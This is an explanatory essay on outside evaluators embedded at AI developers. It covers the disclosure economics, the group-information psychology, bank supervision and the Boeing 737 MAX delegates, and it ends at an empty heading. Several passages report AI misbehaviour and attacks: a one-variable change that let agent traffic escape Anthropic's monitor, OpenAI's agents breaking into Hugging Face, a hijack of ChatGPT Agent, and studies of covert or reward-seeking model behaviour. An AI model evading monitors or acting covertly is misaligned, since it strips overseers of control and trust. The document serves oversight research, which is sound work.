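# Information sharing by overseers stationed inside AI developers

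## What embedded overseers are and what AI developers have promised

An embedded overseer is someone an outside body sends to work inside an organisation and monitor it. Industries where a hidden failure can hurt people far away have long had such overseers. In the United States, government inspectors work inside nuclear power stations and meat plants, and examiners work inside large banks. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT AI models, promised to let outsiders into their companies in a similar way, with nearly the same access as employees. Most of these outsiders come from small research organisations. The outsiders have no legal powers, so what they learn depends on what the company agrees to show them and what its staff think to tell them.

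### Four kinds of overseer

Embedded overseers differ in who sends them, who pays them and what the law allows them to demand.

An *embedded evaluator* comes from a private or nonprofit evaluation organisation and works inside the developer by agreement. The most prominent organisation providing such evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Either the developer or the evaluation organisation may pay for the work. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The contract determines the evaluator's rights. If the developer withholds a document, the evaluator can object, say so publicly if the contract permits, or leave.

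A *resident regulator* is a government inspector or examiner who works at the regulated organisation under legal powers. The state employs the regulator but often recovers the cost through fees on the industry. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the American laws that authorise on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. If the organisation refuses a request, the regulator can point to a statute, and the regulator's agency can impose penalties.

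A *liaison officer*, also known as a detailee, is sent by one organisation to another to carry information between them. Intelligence services use such postings heavily. The sending organisation usually keeps paying the officer's salary, and the officer has no authority over the hosts and sees only what they choose to share. A *company delegate* is an employee of the overseen company whom the regulator authorises to act on its behalf. In American aviation, for example, employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their own company's designs. The delegate has legal authority from the regulator, but works for an employer with an interest in how the delegate uses it.

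### Three passages of information

For any kind of overseer, information must pass through three steps before it helps anyone outside the company. First, the overseer must get it from the developer's systems, documents and staff. The overseer must then pass it to the home organisation, which sent the overseer and to which the overseer answers. Colleagues there can check the overseer's interpretation of the evidence and compare it with what they know from other sources. Finally, the information must reach the developer's board, a government or the public, who can act on it.

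Any one of these steps can fail while the others work. An evaluator may see everything but not be allowed to discuss it with colleagues, or a nonprofit may know of a serious flaw but have no right to publish it. Some of these obstacles exist for good reason. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, confidentiality agreements and having lawyers review notes before they leave the building. These measures protect trade secrets and keep dangerous knowledge from thieves, but they also slow the flow of information from the evaluator to the home organisation.

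### What an insider can see

Most outside testing of AI models has been done through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester send prompts to a model and read its replies. Outside access of this kind can be enough to find serious faults in a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijack of the agent into an attack that succeeded about half the time.

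API access is much less useful for judging what a developer does with its own models. AI companies now run agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to write their code, run their experiments and help train the next models. The damage such an agent could do depends on its permissions, how it is monitored and what staff do when a monitor raises a flag, none of which is visible through an API.

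Charnock and colleagues give an example from METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026. METR's evaluator was attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote testers, but they would have trouble confirming that it matched the original, which changes all the time.

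An evaluator on site can also follow up on questions more easily, by talking to the engineers who built a safeguard, sitting in on their meetings and asking for more records when the first batch raises doubts. The evaluator can compare what the company has handed over with what goes on in the office, which gives some chance of noticing an omission. Working on site may also be more secure. Deep remote access requires sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On site, the evaluator can use a computer supplied by the company in a locked room.

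It is less clear how much of this depends on being in the building. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an embedded evaluator could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee, and that outside testers can also interview staff and request documents. Some outside testers already get a good deal of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. Embedding adds more to the study of live systems and working habits than to the study of a model that the developer can share over a secure connection.

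Developers also worry that people on site may overhear trade secrets outside the scope of their review, or find improprieties that expose the company to lawsuits. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, so each person stationed at a developer is unavailable for other testing. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these drawbacks. They base that judgement on two short pilots and the record of other industries, and nobody has yet measured the benefits against the drawbacks.

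### From pledge to contract

In one pilot, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic. In the other, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a standing promise that the company would host embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies at the leading edge of AI should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up, and it proposes embedded evaluators as a way to check that they do. Each such company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the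 aims their developers intend. The alignment assessment would cover the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal on X, where he praised the idea of giving evaluators much the same access as staff and promised that OpenAI would do likewise, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, OpenAI said that company and assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts, as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That condition fits poorly with the pledge, because an employee who notices something odd can usually look into it, while an assessor with a fixed scope may have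 to ask first.

"Employee-like" needs a reference point, since an accountant and a research engineer at the same company see very different things. Charnock and colleagues propose parity of access, meaning that the evaluator should see what the developer's own staff see when they carry out similar risk assessments.

Outside evaluators soon proposed conditions for the offer. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called on every leading company to admit several independent organisations and let them be open about their methods, findings and the limits of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which followed on 30 September, welcomed the commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without access, resources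 and some influence over the company's decisions.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of Accenture, which already had commercial ties to Anthropic. According to Reuters, when Anthropic announced this in September, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that it was still undecided how to fund these outsiders, how much access to give them and to whom they should report. The accord's wording would allow either a team with desks in the building or a firm that visits once a year.

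The first arrangement that resembles Amodei's description began in October. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

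Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. The lowest, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is for narrow investigations that need approval to be published. The middle tier is for reviews with more information and a freer right to publish. The highest tier gives employee-like access, which only METR has.

A published result followed three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR calls it a high-access assessment. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

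On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Terms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff on site with employee-like access | Reuters |
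| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and alignment | Early stage, with more limited access than METR | Reuters |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | thezvi |
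| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR's own proposal | thezvi |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 | thezvi |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | thezvi |

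METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Models can learn to pursue these rewards in ways their developers did not want, so the largest such training run is a sensible place to look for this behaviour.

### How the contracts compare with the pledges

OpenAI's agreements give assessors much more than API access. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved partway through training, and may talk with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the engagements are short, that assessors cannot read the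 company's Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams.

The agreements fall further short of the pledge in what they cover than in how long assessors stay. None of the four has an assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi observes, though this was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October, said that before he left he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, in talks that sounded "not even close" to what Altman had promised.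 He has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his account. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a broader METR assessment of its monitoring is pending agreement on scope, but the company has not yet fulfilled the pledge of employee-like access.

METR already has access at Anthropic and has published, so the open questions are whether its team hears about problems early and whether it would keep that access after a finding that hurts the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, the leaders of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support for embedding, which does not bind them as a contract would.

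None of the arrangements in the table puts a government official inside a developer. The legal duties that Charnock and colleagues cite are less demanding than embedding. An Illinois statute requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed that American legislation require embedded evaluators. Under such a law, the evaluators would still be private employees, not regulators, but a developer could no longer end the arrangement at will.

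## Why being on site does not guarantee disclosure

However good their access, the six METR staff at Anthropic cannot read everything or always know whom to ask. Much of what they learn will have to come through proactive disclosure, in which someone tells them something relevant before they ask. A company may keep quiet because it benefits from doing so, or its employees may keep quiet because nobody realises that the overseer is missing a fact. Economists have modelled deliberate silence since about 1980, and psychologists have studied unintentional silence in the laboratory since 1985.

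### How silence can reveal bad news

If evidence is easy to check, an overseer may hardly need to ask for it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who does not. The buyer can check any claim afterwards at no cost, so the seller cannot lie but is free to say very little. Grossman's example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

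Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for what he calls games of persuasion, in which an interested party supplies evidence to a decision-maker. In one of his examples, a regulated firm reports to a regulator. The regulator assumes that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Even a firm with mediocre results can gain by disclosing them. Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that each developer can prove its own score. If the overseer gave every silent developer the average score of 0.5, all those above 0.5 would do better by showing their proof. Only developers below 0.5 would stay silent, and their average is 0.25. Those above 0.25 would then disclose too, which would lower the average of the rest to 0.125, and so on until only the worst developer had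 no reason to disclose. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Grossman argues that a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against fraud when information is free to share and check. By the same reasoning, a developer would need no duty to notify an embedded overseer, because a ban on lying would be enough. But the buyers in Grossman's example know that the seller has counted the apples, while an overseer often does not know whether the developer has gathered the relevant information.

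### When the overseer cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors are unsure whether they have any such information. A manager with no forecast cannot easily prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and pass for one who has none. Investors value a silent firm less, but still more than they would if they knew its manager had the worst possible forecast.

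Overseers of AI developers face the same ambiguity. If a developer has published nothing on whether its model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, its researchers may have tested this and disliked the result, or they may never have tested it.

A small example shows roughly how much a developer can hide this way. Let *x* be the developer's true level of safety on some question, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer has proof of *x* with probability *p* and wants the overseer's estimate of *x* to be as high as possible. Suppose it shows its proof when *x* is at or above a cut-off *t* and stays silent otherwise.

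The overseer then meets silence in two situations. With probability 1 − *p*, the developer has no proof, and *x* averages 1/2. With probability *pt*, the developer has proof of a value below *t*, and *x* averages *t*/2. Weighting the averages by their probabilities gives the overseer's estimate after silence, *m*:

*m* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

At the cut-off, the developer must be indifferent between showing its proof, which earns an estimate of *t*, and staying silent, which earns *m*. Setting *m* equal to *t* and rearranging gives

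*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

The positive solution is *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 0.75, *s* is 0.5 and *t* is one third, so a developer with proof hides the worst third of possible results. If *p* is 0.96, *s* is 0.2 and the developer hides the worst sixth. As *p* approaches 1, the cut-off *t* falls to zero, which gives Grossman's result of full disclosure.

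Putting an overseer on site raises *p*, the probability the overseer assigns to the developer having a result. An evaluator who attends planning meetings and sees the list of experiments knows that staff ran a particular test, so the developer can no longer explain its silence by claiming to have no result. But however high *p* goes, any results the developer still hides are the worst ones. If results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and *p* = 0.75, the hidden results average one sixth, while an overseer who hears nothing estimates one third. The worst results usually matter most in safety work, so halving the share that is hidden removes less than half of the problem.

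Silence is also more likely to conceal a bad result as *p* rises. In this example, the developer is silent with probability *s*, and a share 1 − *s* of those silences conceals a bad result. At *p* = 0.75, the developer is silent half the time, and half of those silences conceal a bad result. At *p* = 0.96, it is silent only a fifth of the time, but the concealing share rises to four in five. In the second case, the overseer underrates a developer that has no evidence, putting its level at one sixth when the true average is one half. That developer has good reason to let the overseer see which tests it has run.

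In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye models something closer to an on-site overseer. Investors have some chance of finding out whether the firm has received information, and the firm withholds less as that chance rises. In the example above, if *p* stays at 0.75 and the overseer has an even chance of learning that proof exists, though not what it shows, a silent developer risks an estimate of only *t*/2, the average of the hidden results. This lowers the cut-off from 0.33 to about 0.26, a modest improvement.

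People on site also hear rumours, some of them false. Guttman and Kremer (2024) model a manager who must decide whether to disclose a value without knowing what outside news, possibly inaccurate, will reach investors. The manager always discloses values above an upper cut-off, never discloses values below a lower one, and sometimes discloses those in between. The outside news changes what happens in the middle range, but the manager still hides the worst values.

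### Penalties for concealment

So far the developer has lost nothing if the overseer later learns that it hid its proof. Let *k* be the expected penalty for concealment, meaning the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost to the developer if discovered, in the same units as the overseer's estimate. Silence then earns a developer with proof *m* − *k*, and the cut-off satisfies *t* = *m* − *k*. Putting in the expression for *m* gives

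*pt*²/2 + (1 − *p* + *pk*)*t* − (1 − *p*)(1/2 − *k*) = 0

The table shows the solutions for several values of *p* and *k*.

| Probability that the developer holds proof (*p*) | Expected penalty (*k*) | Share of proofs withheld | Overseer's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.96 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.32 |
| 0.75 or 0.96 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 |

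A moderate penalty reduces concealment more than a large rise in *p* does, and the two work well together. A penalty of 0.5 ends concealment whatever the value of *p*. If no developer hides anything, the overseer assumes that a silent developer has no result to share and estimates 0.5, so a developer with the worst possible result could gain at most 0.5 by hiding it.

If discovery is unlikely, an expected penalty of 0.5 requires a large penalty on discovery. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, that penalty would have to be 5, or five times the difference between the overseer's best and worst possible opinions. An overseer on site can reduce the penalty needed by making discovery more likely. An embedded evaluator depends on this more than a resident regulator does, because the evaluator cannot impose fines.

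It would not be enough for the overseer to correct the estimate after discovering the truth. If discovery is uncertain and the developer then loses only what it gained by hiding a bad result, it still gains on average from hiding, and at *p* = 0.75 it goes on hiding the worst third. The penalty has to exceed the gain by enough to make up for the concealments that nobody discovers.

Penalties for concealment can also remove a developer's reason to test. Without a penalty, at *p* = 0.75, a developer that runs the test can expect an average estimate of about 0.56, because it shows good results and hides bad ones. A developer that does not run it gets 0.33, so testing is worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.5, both can expect 0.5, and a developer that cares only about the overseer's opinion has no reason to pay for the test. A rule against hiding results therefore works best alongside a requirement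 to run the test.

### How far the assumptions hold

Disclosure usually has a cost in practice. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaches Dye's explanation alongside an earlier one by Robert Verrecchia (1983), in which firms keep quiet because disclosure is costly. If showing proof costs the developer in the example an amount *c*, and the overseer is certain that proof exists, the developer hides everything below 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, it hides the worst fifth. For an AI developer, such costs include the risk of exposing trade secrets or being sued. A confidentiality agreement reduces these costs, so telling an embedded evaluator costs the developer less than telling the public.

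The evidence must also be easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Many safety claims are more like the doctor's. An overseer can confirm that a monitor flagged 40 of 50 planted attacks, but will struggle to confirm that managers take warnings seriously. Grossman proposes covering qualities that nobody can check with a warranty against a visible event, such as a car breaking down. A warranty suits common, modest failures better than rare and severe ones, where the developer would pay only after the harm.

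Milgrom acknowledges that his proof also assumes the decision-maker can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as easily as any other. He suggests that a theorist could relax this assumption by making the amount of evidence random and impossible to verify, but he does not explore that case. Overseers are usually in that situation, because they can check whether a test report is accurate far more easily than whether there was another report.

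An overseer who cannot review all the evidence is at a disadvantage even when they know how much exists. Milgrom considers a salesman with *N* pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only some of them. In the equilibrium he finds, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer is not fooled on average, and infers that the rest are no better than the worst item reported, but does not know how much worse they are. An overseer whose hosts choose which documents to present is in the buyer's position. The overseer could prevent this kind of selection by choosing some of the documents personally or drawing them at random.

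Unravelling also depends on the overseer's willingness to assume the worst when a company stays silent. Milgrom's game has another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant report. An overseer who shares an office with the company's staff may hesitate to put such a suspicion in writing, and one who colludes with them will not do it. Grossman assumes that buyer and seller never meet again, because he wants to examine the conditions that most favour concealment. An overseer who stays for months can check early statements against later events, which should make deliberate concealment harder if the overseer remains sceptical.

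The least realistic assumption is probably that the developer knows what evidence it has. The example treats the developer as one person who looks at the proof and decides what to do. A real developer employs thousands of people, and the evidence of a problem may be split among several of them. One engineer may know that a monitor drops some of its records, and another that an agent has permission to change settings, without either of them seeing the danger. Nobody has decided to hide anything, so neither suspicion nor penalties will lead to disclosure.

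### Silence without anything to hide

Psychologists study this problem with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which each member of a group holds part of the evidence and the best choice becomes clear only when members combine what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Eight of the facts about A were good, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. Students read the descriptions alone, handed them back, and met in groups of four to decide.

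In some groups, every student read all the facts. In others, each student saw only two of A's eight good points, but all four of its bad points. One version also gave each student all four of B's good points and only one of its four bad ones, so that B looked best to most people. Another version led some students to favor B and others C. The members of every group had all the facts between them, and the experimenters had warned everyone that others might know things they did not.

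Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion made matters slightly worse. In the version that favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before they talked to 75% afterwards. All seven of the split-information groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

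Stasser and Titus give two reasons. First, a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Second, people tend to remember and repeat points in favour of the option they already prefer. In a memory test after the discussion, students in the split-information groups remembered more good points about the winner than before, but not noticeably more of the bad points that their colleagues could have told them.

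Later experiments repeated the finding with many tasks. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. In the 23 studies that measured what groups talked about, the correlation between how widely members held information and how much they discussed it was 0.69, where 0 would mean equal attention to shared and unshared facts. The paper converts this into a gap of 1.38 standard deviations. The usual formula gives about 1.9, but the effect is large on either figure. The correlation was higher for matters of judgement (0.86), which make up much of risk assessment, than for problems with a demonstrably correct answer (0.62), though the higher figure comes from only four studies.

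Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a larger share of the discussion on what everyone already knew. Adding an evaluator to a large meeting may therefore do little to bring out what one quiet engineer knows.

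Professional training does not remove the bias. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose, with some facts known to all three and the rest divided among them. The physicians raised the shared facts earlier and more often. Language models may have the same problem. *Consilience* (2026) describes a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which groups of language models repeat many of the same failures. This is a reason for caution if an overseer has a team of AI agents sort through a developer's records.

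It helps to get people to mention facts that nobody else has. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that all members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that team performance correlated more strongly with sharing unique facts (0.50) than with general openness (0.32). An office where people talk freely is useful to an overseer, but a habit of asking each person what they know that the others do not is more useful.

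In the same meta-analysis, groups tended to share more information when discussion was structured (a correlation of 0.41), for example by an instruction to go through all the facts before deciding. They also tended to share more when members were similar (0.22), which puts a visitor from another organisation at a small disadvantage. Familiarity may offset some of it. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a fictional crime. When each member held unique clues, groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and one stranger were both more likely to succeed than groups of strangers. The mixed group resembles an evaluator joining an existing team, and its success suggests that one newcomer need not stop the others from pooling what they know.

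Even a complete exchange of facts may not lead to a sound judgment. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* describes an experiment in which participants first received partial information about job candidates and then read the record of a discussion that contained all of it. They hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. Similarly, an overseer who spends the first week in presentations by the developer's safety staff may judge awkward facts that arrive in the second month in light of the impression those presentations left.

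Initial disagreement seems to protect against this, though the evidence is mixed. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that groups made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. Stasser and Titus had expected the same, but their groups divided between B and C chose A no more often than the groups that leaned towards B.

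These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for an overseer on site in some ways. The students had to rely on memory, had a single discussion, and had nobody whose job was to ask questions, while an evaluator on site has records to consult and time to follow up. The experiments also understate the problem in other ways. Each student knew which decision the facts were for, but an engineer who notices a fault in a logging system may not know that an evaluator is judging whether the logs can be trusted. Unlike the students, the engineer may also be afraid to raise it.

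### What closer supervision has changed at banks

Economists have better data on whether close oversight changes what companies do than on whether it makes them share information. Most of the data comes from American banks, whose supervisors keep records of their work and whose risks appear in published accounts.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. Supervisors give more attention to the largest banks in their own district than those banks' size and complexity would explain. The study therefore matched banks that were among the largest in their district with similar-sized banks that ranked lower in other districts. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning lower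 profits. The study compares levels of supervision, but does not separate the hours examiners spent inside a bank from the hours they spent on it elsewhere.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied the 1983 move of a federal supervisor's district office from Little Rock to Dallas. The office oversaw savings institutions in Texas and neighbouring states, and most of its supervisory staff did not move with it. Examinations became less frequent, though the rules stayed the same, and savings institutions in the district took more risk than comparable institutions elsewhere. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the institutions' own behaviour did not prompt the move. However, it again concerns the amount of supervision, and the district lost experienced staff as well as having fewer examinations.

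*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, examines banks whose federal regulator closed the local field office that had supervised them. Compared with similar banks in the same place and period, these banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own capital, and ran a higher risk of failure. Nearby supervisors seem to restrain banks in a way that distant ones do not, perhaps because they pick up information that never reaches a written report. But the nearby supervisors in this study were based in a local field office, not inside the bank.

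None of the three studies compares permanently stationed bank examiners with visiting ones or measures how much the banks disclosed. Their findings are consistent with the idea that closer supervision raises the expected penalty for misconduct, but banks may also behave better because examiners give good advice or use their legal power to order changes, a power that embedded evaluators lack.

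## Choosing the overseer, the paymaster and the length of stay

Public agencies chose and paid the supervisors in these bank studies and decided how long they stayed at a bank. No public agency does this for overseers at AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own embedded evaluators. Developers pay for some of the work and donors pay for the rest. Postings range from six weeks at OpenAI to the ongoing access that Amodei promised at Anthropic. These choices affect what overseers can find out and what they could lose by reporting it.

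### Who could do the work

| Overseer | Expertise | Legal power | Capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Good where the agency can attract specialists | A legislature can let them demand records and impose penalties | Depends on budgets and public pay scales | No need to please the developer, but open to political pressure |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Strong on dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour | Only what the contract grants | A few dozen people each | Donors can replace fees, but the evaluator still needs access |
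| Commercial firms | Mixed; often strong on auditing and business systems | Only what the contract grants | Can grow quickly if someone pays | Weak if the firm does other business with the developer |
| Company delegates | Know the product best | Borrowed from the regulator | Large, since the staff are already there | Weakest: the developer pays and promotes them |

The best argument for government staff is their legal power, because private evaluators have little to bargain with. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the GPT-6 Astra model before its release. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that independent work often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that legal mandates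 would be needed to change this. But governments would find it hard to hire people who can judge a training run, because those people can earn far more at AI developers.

Nonprofits have much of the relevant expertise but few staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, CNBC (2026) reports. Placing a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people. Money is becoming less of an obstacle. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Training evaluators takes longer than raising funds, and people who already have the skills tend to know the people they would be assessing. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and AI evaluation, told NPR that experts' careers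 have probably crossed with those of company staff.

Commercial firms can expand faster. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. But a commercial firm may hope to sell the developer other products or to be acquired by it. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests good motives, but an evaluator that could receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

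Some lawmakers favour a mixed system in which the government licenses private evaluators to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California's governor recently signed two bills on such evaluators, and a bill in Congress includes them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom designed the scheme, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it does less to prevent financial dependence if each developer still picks and pays its own evaluator from the licensed list.

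### Boeing's delegates

A government that wanted to oversee AI developers without hiring hundreds of specialists might appoint company employees as its delegates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had used such delegates for decades when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing chose them from its own engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a flight-control program called MCAS, acting on a false reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

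The committee found that Boeing learned of the danger in 2012. During a simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of Boeing's delegates knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

A year later, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agreed. The committee treats these episodes as evidence of a conflict of interest in the arrangement itself. Boeing's own 2016 survey of its delegates supports that reading, since 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

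The delegates had better access than any embedded evaluator is likely to get, and the expertise to understand what they saw. The information still did not reach the agency they represented. Giving the work to government employees would not have fully solved the problem, because the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, in one case over the protection of the rudder cables. Congress kept the delegates, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects and bars the manufacturer from interfering with their work for the agency.

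### What an overseer gains by keeping quiet

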